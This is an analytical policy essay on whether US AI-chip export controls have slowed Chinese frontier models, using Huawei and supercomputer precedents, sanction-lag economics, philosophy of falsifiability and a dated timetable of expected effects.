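Patience's forecast is the most useful of these because it gives a period, a direction and a condition that would end the widening. The nine-month figure is less informative than it seems, because a single reading of nine months in 2027 would be within the normal variation. Epoch AI's series has already been as high as 14 months, and AISI's range for 2025 went up to ten. Nine months would also be only two or three months above the autumn reading, which at 15-fold annual growth in effective compute corresponds to less than a doubling of the compute gap. The forecast also depends on the action against distillation,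 so if it came true, we could not credit the chip rules alone.

### What the November rule can have caused so far

A developer that started a training run as long as V3's on 19 November, the day the remote-access rule took effect, would finish on 15 January 2027 and would still have to prepare the model for release, so nobody could have released a frontier model trained wholly under the rule by early December.

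The latest gap readings compare models trained before the rule took effect on 19 November. Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 by August, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Claude Fable 5.2 was at the top of the ECI by 17 November. Kimi K3.1 Pro had its score of 47 by 27 November, eight days after the rule took effect, so Moonshot must have trained it earlier. The 18-point difference on the Artificial Analysis index therefore cannot be an effect of the rule on training.

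A wider gap in December 2026 could still be an effect of earlier rules, since the October 2023 revision and the H20 order of April 2025 have had time to affect released models. It could equally come from a strong American release, another change of method or less distillation. Anyone who attributes the gap to export controls therefore has to say which rule they mean, and the dates exclude the rule on renting.

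A postponed release is different, because a developer can lose a cluster partway through its work. Judging by the dates, the rule could therefore have delayed Z.ai's GLM-5.5, but a model due in November should have finished its main training run before the rule existed. The rule could have interrupted the last stages or taken away the chips Z.ai needed to serve the model. If it did neither, the model was already late before the rule.

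Chinese firms were also short of overseas computing before the rule. Kok and colleagues cite a Reuters report of 12 November that these firms were scrambling to secure it, and Oracle had withdrawn from its reported deal with Tencent earlier that month. Some of Z.ai's delay may come from suppliers who acted in anticipation of a rule, which would still make it an effect of American policy. Z.ai has not published its original schedule, where it was training the model, or the day its operator cut it off, and an outsider would need all three to attribute the delay to the rule itself.

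A postponement can also widen the measured gap without any model being weaker. American companies keep releasing models, while each month of delay makes the best Chinese model a month older. By early December this could have added at most a few weeks, too little to show up in any of these measures. If GLM-5.5 slips to the end of March 2027, the delay could add about four months, provided that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot release nothing better before then.

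## How long earlier technology restrictions took to show

Two earlier American chip restrictions are old enough for outsiders to date their effects, unlike the November rule. A 2015 restriction stopped Intel from supplying Chinese supercomputer centres, and a 2020 restriction cut off Huawei's supply of phone processors. Economists have also measured how the effects of sanctions change over the years.

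### Huawei's phones

In late 2018 Huawei and Apple were the only companies selling phones with 7-nanometre processors. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designed the company's Kirin processors, and TSMC made them in Taiwan. BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. According to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, American suppliers kept selling Huawei many chips they made abroad, and Huawei replaced others with its own designs.

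The next rule took effect on 15 May 2020. Foreign factories now needed a licence to ship chips to Huawei if they had made them to Huawei's designs with American equipment, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List* (2020). Factories had 120 days to deliver chips already in production, until 14 September according to Technology's Legal Edge's *Commerce Department Targets Huawei with Additional Export Control Restrictions* (2020). In August BIS extended the requirement to all chips made with American technology, whoever designed them. TSMC stopped making Kirin chips on 15 September, Asia Times reports.

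Huawei used those four months to stockpile, and Fortune (2021) reports that the rush cut the company's cash flow by 61.5 per cent, to $5.4 billion. In September 2020 Counterpoint Research relayed one expert's estimate that Huawei held about 10 million Kirin 9000s, its newest processor, enough for about half a year of shipments. Huawei slowed phone production in the last quarter of 2020, and in November it sold its sister brand Honor, which could then buy foreign chips again.

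Huawei shipped 240 million phones in 2019. In 2021 it shipped 35 million, according to figures from the research firm Omdia in PhoneArena's *U.S. bans lead to a decline of over 81%* (2022). That was 81.6 per cent fewer than in 2020, which implies 2020 shipments of about 190 million. Huawei's share of the world market fell from 15 per cent to 3 per cent. Part of the decline came from the loss of Honor, which Huawei had sold and which shipped 39.8 million phones in 2021. If Honor's phones are included, the decline from 2020 is about 60 per cent. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, later said annual shipments had fallen to around 20 million, according to Deng in *Tech war*.

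The processors lasted much longer than half a year. HiSilicon's share of the world's phone processors was 16 per cent in the second quarter of 2020. Gizmochina gives 3 per cent for the second quarter of 2021, then 2, 1 and 1 per cent for the next three quarters. Yuan (2022) reports that the share was 0.4 per cent in the second quarter of 2022 and almost zero in the third, when Counterpoint judged that the stock had run out.

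Huawei's phone sales in China rose 4.8 per cent year on year in the third quarter of 2022, although the whole market shrank (Counterpoint Research, *China Smartphone Sales Fall 12% YoY in Q3 2022*, 2022). Huawei had switched to other firms' chips, and Communications Today reports that its new Mate 50 phones ran on Qualcomm processors and had no 5G connection. BIS had kept granting some licences to Huawei's suppliers. CSIS cites a Reuters count of 113 licences, worth $61 billion, between November 2020 and April 2021. Judging the rule by sales alone would have shown a small recovery just as Huawei's own processors ran out.

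Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a 5G phone with a 7-nanometre HiSilicon processor made by SMIC, on 29 August 2023. The company gained market share that quarter, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Global Smartphone Market Reaches its Lowest Q3 Levels in a Decade* (2023). CSIS reports that Huawei then expected to sell about 40 million phones in 2023, and that suppliers' analysts expected it to sell 60 million in 2024, a quarter of what it sold in 2019. In the third quarter of 2024, HiSilicon's revenue from phone chips was 178 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to PhoneArena's *Huawei's HiSilicon chip unit shows stunning year-over-year growth in Q3*.

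The table counts months from the rule and from the last permitted deliveries, using the middle of the quarter where no exact date exists.

| Event | Date | Months after the rule | Months after the last deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| First effect: slower phone production, sale of Honor | November 2020 | 6 | 2 |
| HiSilicon's share down from 16 to 3 per cent | Second quarter of 2021 | 12 | 8 |
| Processor stock finished | Third quarter of 2022 | 27 | 23 |
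| Partial recovery: Mate 60 Pro | 29 August 2023 | 39 | 35 |

When the full effect showed depends on the measure. Most of the fall in sales had happened by 2021, but Huawei did not run out of its own processors until more than a year later. The rule also caused only part of the decline. Google had withdrawn its Android services from new Huawei phones in May 2019, and Fortune blames this for much of the damage outside China, where shipments fell 41 per cent in the last quarter of 2020.

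### Stocks that sell out and stocks that stay

Each phone Huawei sold used a processor from its stock, so it could make the stock last longer only by selling fewer phones. According to CSIS, it saved its chips for premium phones and network equipment. The drop in sales was visible within months.

Training a model does not use up the chips, so an AI developer that owns its chips would take longer to show trouble than the two months Huawei took. The two-month interval is a better guide for a laboratory that loses access to a rented cluster. Huawei's phone business also resembles serving AI models, where a firm short of chips has to turn users away.

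Huawei's slower-selling products are a closer parallel to the AI case. CnTechPost's *TSMC reportedly helped Huawei stockpile 2 million 5G base station chips* (2020) relays a Bloomberg report that TSMC had delivered enough base station chips to last at least through 2021, more than fifteen months after the cut-off. TechInsights' *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop* identified a TSMC-made HiSilicon processor, packaged in the last week of August 2020, in a later Huawei laptop. The same rule therefore affected Huawei's products at very different speeds, depending on how quickly each product used up its chips.

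Huawei's recovery is harder to generalise from. SMIC had been working on the process behind the Mate 60's chip since at least early 2020, before the rule existed, and was selling simpler 7-nanometre chips by July 2022. BIS also approved licences worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's suppliers between November 2020 and April 2021. Industry sources told CSIS that Huawei had most likely designed the chip with pirated American software. The substitute therefore took three years with a head start and a rule that still let supplies through, and a tighter rule might have delayed it further.

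The phone also came back with chip technology that Huawei had reached five years earlier, in 2018. That was good enough to sell phones, since many customers in China wanted a Huawei. A developer trying to match the newest American models gains less from this kind of recovery, because American firms keep adding better chips. Huawei's AI chips depend on the same manufacturer and have the same weakness.

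### Intel processors for Chinese supercomputers

In 2015 the world's fastest supercomputer was Tianhe-2 in Guangzhou, which ran on Intel processors. TOP500's *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel With a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China* says the machine's owners planned to use more Intel chips to double its peak speed that year to 110 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second).

The Commerce Department told Intel in August 2014 that it needed a licence for the processors, and then refused one, as Intel confirmed to The Register (2015) in April 2015. In February 2015 the department put four technical centres associated with Tianhe-2 on the Entity List. According to *High performance computing* (2015), the department cited the use of Tianhe-2 and an older machine in "nuclear explosive activities". China responded by requiring licences to export its own supercomputing hardware, effective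 August 2015.

In June 2016 another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place in the world ranking with processors designed in China. That was fourteen months after the refusal became public and twenty-two months after Intel learned that it needed a licence. Engineers can hardly have designed and manufactured a processor and built a record machine around it in fourteen months, so the work must have begun earlier. The interval reflects how close China already was to having a substitute, and is a poor measure of how long it would take to develop one from nothing.

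This case matches AI better than the phones do in one respect, because the refusal left Tianhe-2 working and blocked only its expansion, as a chip ban does to a training cluster. The first effect was immediate because the centre had planned an upgrade for that year and did not yet have the chips.

TaihuLight's substitute processors are a less useful precedent for AI. A government that wants one record-setting supercomputer can concentrate its money and best engineers on it, and needs the processors only once. AI developers need new chips every year and software that ordinary engineers can use. Still, TaihuLight gives some support to the argument in CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* that China may need only enough chips for one leading laboratory.

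### Sanctions that fade and sanctions that deepen

Economists have long disagreed about whether sanctions become more effective with time. Dizaji and van Bergeijk (2013), in *Potential early phase success and ultimate failure of economic sanctions*, argue that the damage is worst at the start. Suppose a country exports one good, imports another and then loses all its trade overnight. Its workers and factories still produce for export, so people have too much of one good and too little of the other. Over the following years it moves workers and capital into making the good it used to import. The country remains poorer than it was with trade, but the extra loss from the sudden break disappears.

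*Early phase success and long run failure of economic sanctions*, a working paper by Dizaji and van Bergeijk (2012), models an oil boycott of Iran as a sudden fall in oil income. It applies a vector autoregression, a set of equations that relates each variable to the recent past of all the others, to 46 years of data. In the model, imports fell for four years after the shock, and investment and income per head fell for five, before recovering. The published article finds that the boycott pushed Iran's political system towards democracy, but that this effect was significant only in the first two years and turned negative after six to seven.

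The lag argument predicts the opposite, with little effect at first and more later. But the Iranian evidence comes from one country and about 46 annual observations. The model also counts any unexpected fall in oil income as a shock, and most of those falls had nothing to do with a boycott.

The evidence on how quickly sanctions achieve their political aims is mixed. The 2012 paper found that 55 per cent of successful sanctions since 1945 achieved their aim within two years. *Why do sanctions need time to work?* (van Bergeijk and van Marrewijk, 1995) used an earlier edition of the same database and found that more than half of the successes had taken two years or more. It also cites a finding that arbitrary rounding had overstated the length of nearly a tenth of the cases by a factor of four or more. Neither count is a firm basis for estimating a specific lag.

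Their 1995 model explains how a sanction that fails at first can still succeed. The target may doubt that the sanction will last, then give in once experience removes that doubt. This works only if the target learns faster than its economy adapts. This reason for expecting a late effect does not apply to chip rules, because they leave a Chinese laboratory with fewer chips whether or not Beijing changes its policy. The part of the model about adaptation does apply, and it allows the target to adapt and build stocks before the sanction begins, as Huawei did.

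*Timing the Impact of Sanctions on Trade* (Dai, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2021) found that sanctions reduce trade more the longer they stay in force. *From Imposition to Lifting* (Kwon, Nagengast and colleagues, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, estimates that complete trade sanctions cut trade between the countries involved by about 58 per cent, and the effect seems stronger after five years. The estimates for later years rest on few episodes, since two of the 37 groups of sanctions studied supply more than half of the observations made while sanctions were in force. The 2021 paper found that trade was already falling before sanctions began, while the 2026 paper found no significant change in that period. Chinese chip buyers, by contrast, bought more before each ban they expected.

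These results are consistent with those for Iran because the two sets measure different things. Trade between two countries can keep shrinking while the harm to the target fades, because the target has found other suppliers or learned to make the goods itself. Huawei's purchases from TSMC stayed near zero after 2020, yet its phone business began to recover in 2023. Similarly, a continuing fall in China's legal imports of American chips would not by itself mean that the effect on Chinese models was growing.

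In the models of adaptation, the sanctioned country settles at a stable, lower level of income and does not have to keep pace with anyone. A Chinese AI laboratory, however, has to adapt while the American frontier advances. This favours the lag argument, because the laboratory's shortage can deepen even as it gets better at coping.

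## When a lag argument can no longer be tested

A chip shortage could deepen for years before Chinese models fall behind, so defenders of the rules may be right to ask for more time. But defenders who never say how much time can explain any result. They can say the rules have yet to take effect if the next Chinese model is close to the American frontier, or that the rules are working if it is far behind.

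### What the author of a testable claim has to state

Evidence can count against a lag argument only if its author commits to four things before anyone knows the result:

- **Start event:** which rule begins the delay, and on what day.
- **Outcome:** what will get worse, on which measure and by how much.
- **Latest date:** when the outcome should have appeared.
- **Leakage:** which other sources of chips would excuse a missing effect, and how large they would have to be.

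Early signs can mislead in both directions. Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* reports that China's semiconductor output fell 17 per cent year on year in the first two months of 2023. The fall seemed to confirm that the October 2022 rule had worked at once, but the figure covered semiconductors in general, and Nvidia was adapting its AI chips to stay below the thresholds. In the other direction, *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, published in spring 2025 by the Washington think tank ITIF, called the policy largely "a failure since day one", which allows for no delay.

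Few defenders of the controls say how much leakage would explain why no effect has appeared. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* quotes one exception, an expert named Sanders, who says the controls are "still effective" even with current levels of smuggling. Anyone who takes that position cannot later blame the same amount of smuggling if no effect appears.

### Popper and Lakatos on failed predictions

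The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he objected that psychoanalysts could explain, after the fact, both a man who tries to drown a child and a man who risks his life to save one, so neither act could count against their theory.

Popper thought scientists could keep a theory after a failed prediction by adding an assumption, as long as the assumption led to a new prediction that could also fail. For example, astronomers in the early nineteenth century found that Uranus was not moving as Newton's laws implied. They supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, calculated where that planet must be, and found Neptune in 1846. Popper called an assumption ad hoc if it rescued a theory without adding a new testable prediction.

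Imre Lakatos, who revised Popper's account, thought scientists were often right to keep a theory that seemed refuted. Copernicus's theory that the Earth moves round the Sun implied that nearby stars should appear to shift against distant ones, but nobody detected the shift until 1838, almost three centuries after he published, because it was too small for earlier telescopes. Lakatos judged a series of theories by whether each new version predicted something unexpected and whether some of those predictions came true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) quotes his complaint that Marxists had protected their theory with additions "all cooked up after the event".

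The core claim of the lag argument is that developers with less compute will eventually build weaker models. The argument also relies on assumptions about chip stockpiles, renting, smuggling and training times, which a defender may revise when a forecast fails. Adding smuggling is reasonable because it implies that restricted chips should turn up in Chinese training runs. Unemployment Labs later found signs of this, though the chips could also have been rented. Saying only that controls take time adds no new prediction to test.

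A claim can still be tested after a long delay. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict that a comet he had seen in 1682 would return in 1758, and it did. Halley had died by then, but others could check his prediction.

### Friedman's long and variable lags

Economists have had a similar dispute about monetary policy. Milton Friedman argued that changes in the money supply affect business only after a long and variable delay. New Monetarism's *What Do We Know About Long and Variable Lags* (2015), a sceptical economist's blog post, quotes his figures. On average over 18 business cycles, growth in the money stock peaked about 16 months before business activity did, and reached its low point about 12 months before business activity reached its own. In individual cycles the interval ranged from 4 to 29 months.

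Friedman gave numbers, so other economists could argue with them. *The Lag in the Effect of Monetary Policy*, a 1971 survey by Hamburger, reports that the economist Culbertson asked why the economy had been so steady in the previous decade if government policy acted with such long delays. Culbertson thought the main effects came within three to six months. Ten years later the two sides had largely switched positions, with Friedman's allies finding short lags and their opponents finding long ones.

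Hamburger found that the measured lag depended heavily on what economists counted as the policy. If they used the money supply, the full effect on national income came within four or five quarters. If they used nonborrowed reserves, the reserves banks hold without borrowing them from the central bank, less than 40 per cent of the effect came within five quarters and the full effect took two and a half years. Estimates of the chip rules' lag differ in a similar way depending on whether they count from October 2022 or October 2023.

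The lag also depended on which outcome was measured. Friedman concluded in 1971 that money takes much longer to affect prices than output, as Batini and Nelson describe in *The Lag from Monetary Policy Actions to Inflation*. Using British and American data from 1953 to 2001, they confirmed that the peak effect on inflation takes more than a year. Thirty years of that data came after Friedman's conclusion and could have contradicted it.

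According to the economics blog Uneasy Money, Friedman also used lags defensively, invoking "unexplained long and variable lags" when evidence suggested that money and prices did not move together as closely as he claimed. The same person can therefore cite a lag as a measured result or as an excuse.

New Monetarism raises two further problems that apply to chips. People who expect a policy may act before it starts, as Chinese firms did when they stockpiled H20s. The supposed effect may also be the cause. The economist Tobin objected that the money supply might be responding to business activity rather than driving it. Similarly, Washington restricted the H20 less than three months after DeepSeek released R1, so a strong Chinese model may have led to a stricter rule.

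### Waiting out the delay

In January 2025 the Foundation for American Innovation wrote that the chip controls "have not yet had an opportunity to fully bite". Lin and Heim similarly wrote in The Wire China, an online magazine, that "export controls need time to take effect".

Asking people to wait for an effect is reasonable while a period stated in advance is still running. The foundation set no deadline, but its figures imply one. It said that the controls came into full effect in October 2023 and that a new chip generation takes two to three years to develop and reach users, which puts the effect between October 2025 and October 2026. It predicted that the American lead in AI hardware would "become clear and compounding", and estimates of compute suggest that this has happened. However, it gave no date by which Chinese models should be weaker.

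Somala's estimated lag of one to two years has passed. He could reasonably extend it if he explained which stage took longer than he expected. One possible explanation is that DeepSeek's main training run grew only about threefold between V3 and V4, so the company did not outgrow its chips as soon as he expected. If so, a much larger run would expose the shortage, and the explanation would fail if DeepSeek completed one without more chips.

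Defenders of the lag argument also need to set the assumptions in their stock-life calculations before they see DeepSeek's next model. Changing those assumptions moves the DeepSeek result from eight months to almost three years, so anyone who chooses them afterwards can make the calculation fit almost any result.

### Moving the start date

Heim and Huang wrote that "Real export restrictions on AI chips only started in October 2023". In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, an early 2026 essay criticising the rules, Paul Triolo says that officials "changed the goalposts" that month. Both mean the revision that stopped sales of the H800.

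Moving the date was sound in this case, because Heim and Huang pointed to the quality of the H800, which others could check, and the supply evidence supports them. The new date also limits their own side's arguments. Anyone who counts from October 2023 has to give up most claims that the rules worked in their first year, including any based on the fall in chip output in early 2023.

Defenders of the export rules could now use the November 2026 rule as a third starting date, arguing that the real controls have only just begun. When BIS announced the rule, it did not name a measurable effect on Chinese models or a date for one. The argument would be sound for rented chips, which supplied about a fifth of China's AI computing, but the earlier rules should still have had some effect on the chips Chinese firms bought. BIS's own reading of the law does not support a fresh start, because the agency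 maintains that the 2023 rule already covered the largest rentals.

If the lag restarts with every new rule, the date by which the effect should appear may never arrive. Washington has tightened the chip rules at least once every two years since October 2022, so with a two-year lag that restarts each time, nobody could yet have said that the effect was late. A defender of the lag argument can avoid this by counting the lag separately for each rule and saying how much of the total effect should come from that rule.

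### Changing the outcome

Officials first restricted AI chips largely because the chips were useful for training. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent* (2026) cites Chris Miller, author of *Chip War*, as saying the National Security Council had concluded that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. AI Frontiers adds that officials were following research suggesting that larger training runs produce more capable models. On that account, the obvious outcome to measure was the strength of Chinese frontier models.

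By 2026 some defenders of the export rules were emphasising how many users Chinese companies could serve. An Asia Society commentary early that year described "a world of difference between building a model and serving it to the planet". It accepted that Chinese laboratories had built globally competitive models, but pointed to problems with their services. Zhipu, for example, had limited new sign-ups for its coding product to 20 per cent of the previous daily number after releasing GLM-4.7.

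Heim and Huang had already named limited service as an effect of the controls in January 2025. At the same time, the Foundation for American Innovation wrote that the controls were less about stopping individual projects than about "constraining China's aggregate AI training resources". CSIS has also described the aim as a wider compute gap. Defenders therefore had several outcomes in mind from early on, and their shift in emphasis to service in 2026 was not an after-the-fact excuse.

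Chinese companies' capacity to serve users still needs its own measure. Heim and Huang noted in 2025 that surges of users had also disrupted American services with far more compute, so a limit on sign-ups does not prove that export rules are to blame. A better measure would be whether Chinese companies ration their users more tightly than American companies facing similar growth. Market share is a poor substitute because anyone can run an open-weight model on their own chips. The Asia Society commentary reports that Chinese open models account for nearly 30 per cent of global open-source AI use, but that is weak evidence of how many users Chinese data centres can serve.

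In July 2025, AI Frontiers found that the rules had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models but might have limited deployment. DeepSeek had restricted access to its service after releasing R1, presumably because it lacked enough chips to meet demand, but the commentary found no clear evidence that shortages were delaying the use of AI in China. Someone defending the lag argument who scores the two outcomes separately, as this commentary does, can report a success on one and a failure on the other. Changing the outcome protects the claim from being disproved only when someone uses a rationed service as proof that a forecast about frontier models was right.

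### Comparing with a world without the rules

The Foundation for American Innovation argued that without the controls China would catch up with the United States and "race quickly past us". Sanders said that the controls impose a "large differential cost" on Chinese AI development. Triolo asked in reply, "What has been slowed and what has been the gain?"

Every judgement about a policy depends on what would have happened without it, so defenders can fairly make this comparison. AI Frontiers gives a good example involving extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. SMIC was due to receive its first one in 2019, but the Dutch government blocked the sale under American pressure. The buyer, the machine and the planned delivery year are therefore all known. The commentary also suggests that SMIC would otherwise have become the world's second-largest producer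 of advanced AI chips. That is less certain, because it assumes that SMIC would have bought more machines, the Chinese government would have increased its support, and Western rivals would have invested less.

Nobody can name a Chinese model that a developer would have released without the chip rules, but a defender of the lag argument can compare developers that faced different limits. If a lack of compute slows progress, laboratories that lose rented clusters should fall further behind than Alibaba or ByteDance, which own large stocks of chips. An observer could test this prediction by checking whether the difference between the two groups grew after the rule on renting took effect, though the comparison would be imperfect because the large platforms are also richer.

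Without such a comparison, a defender of the rules can say that China "would be further ahead" if they didn't exist, whatever the capability gap turns out to be and even if Chinese models overtake American ones. This defence also fits badly with the lag argument. If the rules are already holding Chinese models back, some of their effect has arrived, and the defender should say how large it is and how much more is to come.

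### How much a missing effect should change a belief

Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the rules slow Chinese models, and a 60 per cent chance that the effect would be visible by now if they do. If no effect has appeared, either the rules work but the effect has not shown, which had a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, or they do not work, which had a probability of 0.50. The person's belief that the rules work should therefore fall to 0.20 / 0.70, or 29 per cent.

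If the person had given only a 10 per cent chance of a visible effect by now, the same evidence would barely lower the belief, to 0.45 / 0.95, or 47 per cent, because the person had not expected to see anything yet.

The size of the original bet also affects how much the person gains from good news. The table assumes a 20 per cent chance that the gap widens for some unrelated reason, such as a strong American release, whether or not the rules work.

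| Chance given to a visible effect by now | Belief if the gap has not widened | Belief if the gap has widened |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 9 per cent | 82 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 29 per cent | 77 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 41 per cent | 69 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 47 per cent | 58 per cent |

A defender of the export rules who said that any effect was unlikely before 2028 could claim little credit for a wider gap between US and Chinese models in 2026. The temporary widening in late 2025 would have been much better evidence for someone who had forecast it.

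The calculation can also allow for leakage. Suppose a person gives a 25 per cent chance that the rules slow Chinese models as currently enforced, a 25 per cent chance that they would do so only with much better enforcement, and a 50 per cent chance that they would not do so either way. Suppose also that the chance of a visible effect by now is 60 per cent in the first case, 10 per cent in the second and zero in the third. If no effect has appeared, the three probabilities become 12, 27 and 61 per cent. The person can still reasonably blame leaks, but should be less confident in the rules as currently enforced. The lack of a visible effect therefore weakens the case for waiting more than the case for better enforcement.

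A defender of the rules can explain away almost any missing effect by assuming a long enough lag. But a claim that evidence can hardly change is little help to officials deciding whether to tighten, keep or relax the rules. Because Friedman believed monetary policy worked with long lags, he wanted central banks to follow a fixed rule. He compared a bank that keeps adjusting policy to a driver steering by the rear-view mirror. Washington has changed its chip rules every four to fourteen months, usually before the effects of an earlier change could have appeared in released models. Defenders who believe in a lag of several years should be wary of treating each strong Chinese model as a reason for another change.

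### The promise that China will become self-sufficient

Critics of the rules also predict a delayed effect. They say the restrictions push China to make its own chips, which will eventually make it independent of American suppliers. In January 2025 Brookings wrote that China would "inevitably" produce its own leading-edge chips, but did not say when. A year later it warned that keeping strict controls would allow increasingly capable Chinese chips to replace American ones. That argument rested partly on AI progress having plateaued. METR's October 2026 assessment that Anthropic was probably improving its models faster than before suggests otherwise.

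ITIF came closer to a testable argument by citing China's goal of at least 70 per cent self-sufficiency in semiconductors by the end of the decade. The goal specifies an outcome and a date, but it is the Chinese government's target, not ITIF's forecast. It also covers the whole semiconductor industry, so China could meet it and still be short of advanced AI chips. The total output of Chinese AI chips and their performance compared with Nvidia's would be better measures.

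ITIF also reported that analysts expected Huawei's next chips, the Ascend 910C and 910D, to perform as well as an H100. By Epoch AI's figures, even the newer Ascend 950 falls well short of an H100, and Huawei's output remains a small fraction of Nvidia's. Four years after the first rule, critics of the rules therefore also have to argue that their predictions need more time.

China has pursued self-sufficiency in semiconductors since 2014, according to the Asia Society commentary, so the rules did not create the ambition. ITIF's own figures list Chinese state funds for the industry in 2014, 2019 (204 billion yuan) and 2024 (344 billion yuan). To show that the rules accelerated this spending, critics need to estimate how much it would have grown without them, which is the same kind of comparison that defenders have to make.

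If Chinese production falls short, critics could blame the controls on chipmaking machines, much as supporters could blame leakage. ITIF supports some of these machine controls, remarking that it is "easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". But a critic who blamed the machine controls would be accepting that one part of the export rules had worked.

Triolo makes an even less definite prediction about Beijing's restrictions on rare earths, which he sees as a response to American export controls. He says their impact "has yet to be felt, but it will be considerable". This has the same form as the lag argument, but the delayed effect is on the United States instead of China.

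| Claim | Start event | Outcome | Latest date | What would excuse failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heim and Huang, January 2025 | October 2023 | Weaker frontier models if runs need 100,000 chips; otherwise limited service and growth | None | Loopholes and smuggling, with no amount given |
| Foundation for American Innovation, January 2025 | October 2023 | A growing American lead in hardware | None, though its figures imply October 2026 | The H20, renting and smuggling, with no amount given |
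| Asia Society, early 2026 | None | Chinese firms struggle to serve users worldwide | None | Smuggling through false paperwork |
| Brookings, January 2025 | None | China makes leading-edge chips | None | None |
| ITIF, spring 2025 | Unclear | 70 per cent self-sufficiency, a Chinese target | End of the decade | None |
| Triolo, early 2026 | April 2025, when Beijing began licensing rare-earth exports | Considerable harm to American industry | None | None |

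### Loopholes that defenders named in advance

Defenders can best answer the charge of making excuses by pointing out that they named the main loopholes before the government closed them. In January 2025 Heim and Huang warned that Chinese firms could still buy the H20 and noted that DeepSeek could legally use foreign cloud providers. The Foundation for American Innovation asked Washington to restrict both. The government required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, and BIS restricted renting chips in November 2026. The House had passed a bill on remote access in 2024, but it did not advance in the Senate.

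These defenders also had evidence that the loopholes mattered. WilmerHale notes that BIS itself had backed legislation on remote access. As with Neptune, the defenders had said where to look, and others then found chips arriving by those routes. That is different from explaining a strong Chinese model by a source of chips that nobody had mentioned before.

The reply has two weaknesses. Defenders did not say how much each loophole would delay the rules' effect, so their statements can't show whether Chinese models did better than the loopholes would explain. Critics had also named some of the same loopholes. In January 2025, Brookings listed the black market and renting as weaknesses of the rules and concluded that the United States would do better to outrun China than to obstruct it.

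The two sides disagree about whether the government can close these routes faster than Chinese firms find others. The record so far does not favour the defenders, since officials took almost a year to ban the H800 after recognising their mistake, and chip rental remained largely open for four years. A defender who expects the government to keep closing loopholes should count the time this takes as part of the lag.

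The November rule leaves fewer loopholes to blame. The main ones are smuggling, licensed sales of the H200, and renting computing power below the threshold, under licence or in the United States. Defenders of the lag argument can estimate the size of each now, before anyone has seen a model trained wholly under the rule. If they wait until such models appear and then blame a route nobody had listed, their explanation will be what Popper called ad hoc.

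## A timetable for expected divergence

After a rule takes effect, a developer first outgrows its chips and then tests, trains and releases a model. Adding the measured length of each stage to the rule's start date gives the date when the first model weakened by a shortage should appear. Both sides could be held to that date, and anyone who disputes it can identify which measurement is wrong.

### The sums

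The table below gives three cases. In each, the developer wants its training runs to grow fivefold a year. In the early case it gets no new chips, and testing, training and release take three months, the shortest time for a developer whose chips are already running. In the central case its chip holdings keep growing at a forecast national rate, and these stages take a typical eight months. The latest case is like the central one, except that the developer can free twice as many chips for one run and its main run lasts nine months, so the stages take 14 months.

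For the October 2023 rule, the count starts on 23 October 2023, when Nvidia had to stop selling the H800. By then Chinese firms had lawfully bought about 216,000 H100-equivalents. Suppose a large platform owned about a quarter of these and could free 25,000 for one training run, a small laboratory could free 4,000, and each had used 2,000 for its last run. In the central and latest cases, both firms' holdings grow 1.9-fold a year, the rate forecast for China as a whole in 2027 if all supply routes stay open.

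For the November 2026 rule, the count starts on 17 February 2027, when existing providers need a licence. The small laboratory rents all its computing, so it has no chips of its own. For the platform, a rough guide is ChinaTalk's April 2026 estimate that China's AI industry needed about 128,000 H100-equivalents dedicated to training. A platform with a fifth of that could free about 25,000, five times the roughly 5,000 that DeepSeek's V4-Pro would have needed for a two-month run. Its holdings then grow by a factor of 1.3 a year, the national growth rate if renting ends.

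| Rule and firm | Case | Free chips ÷ last run | Net growth (g/s) | Stock life (months) | Testing, training and release (months) | First weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023, platform | Early | 12.5 | 5 | 19 | 3 | August 2025 |
| | Central | 12.5 | 2.63 | 31 | 8 | January 2027 |
| | Latest | 25 | 2.63 | 40 | 14 | April 2028 |
| October 2023, small laboratory | Early | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | June 2024 |
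| | Central | 2 | 2.63 | 9 | 8 | March 2025 |
| | Latest | 4 | 2.63 | 17 | 14 | May 2026 |
| November 2026, platform | Early | 5 | 5 | 12 | 3 | May 2028 |
| | Central | 5 | 3.85 | 14 | 8 | December 2028 |
| | Latest | 10 | 3.85 | 21 | 14 | January 2030 |
| November 2026, small laboratory | Early | None | – | 0 | 3 | May 2027 |
| | Central | None | – | 0 | 8 | October 2027 |
| | Latest | None | – | 4, to install other chips | 14 | August 2028 |

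### Dates that have already passed

All three dates for a small laboratory under the 2023 rule had passed by May 2026, and the capability gap had not widened permanently. Small laboratories such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai built several of the best Chinese models of that period, so this result counts against the rule as the government enforced it. Defenders can reply that these laboratories rented or smuggled the chips they could not buy, and the traces of Blackwell chips in their models support that. But defenders who give this reply are treating the November 2026 rule as the real test for small laboratories, and should accept the dates that follow from it.

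The early date for platforms was August 2025. The gap widened in the second half of that year, but the increase had disappeared by mid-2026. The central date is January 2027, so a defender can still say that the effect on platforms is due. After April 2028, a defender would have to explain why platforms had more chips, or smaller ambitions, than the table assumes.

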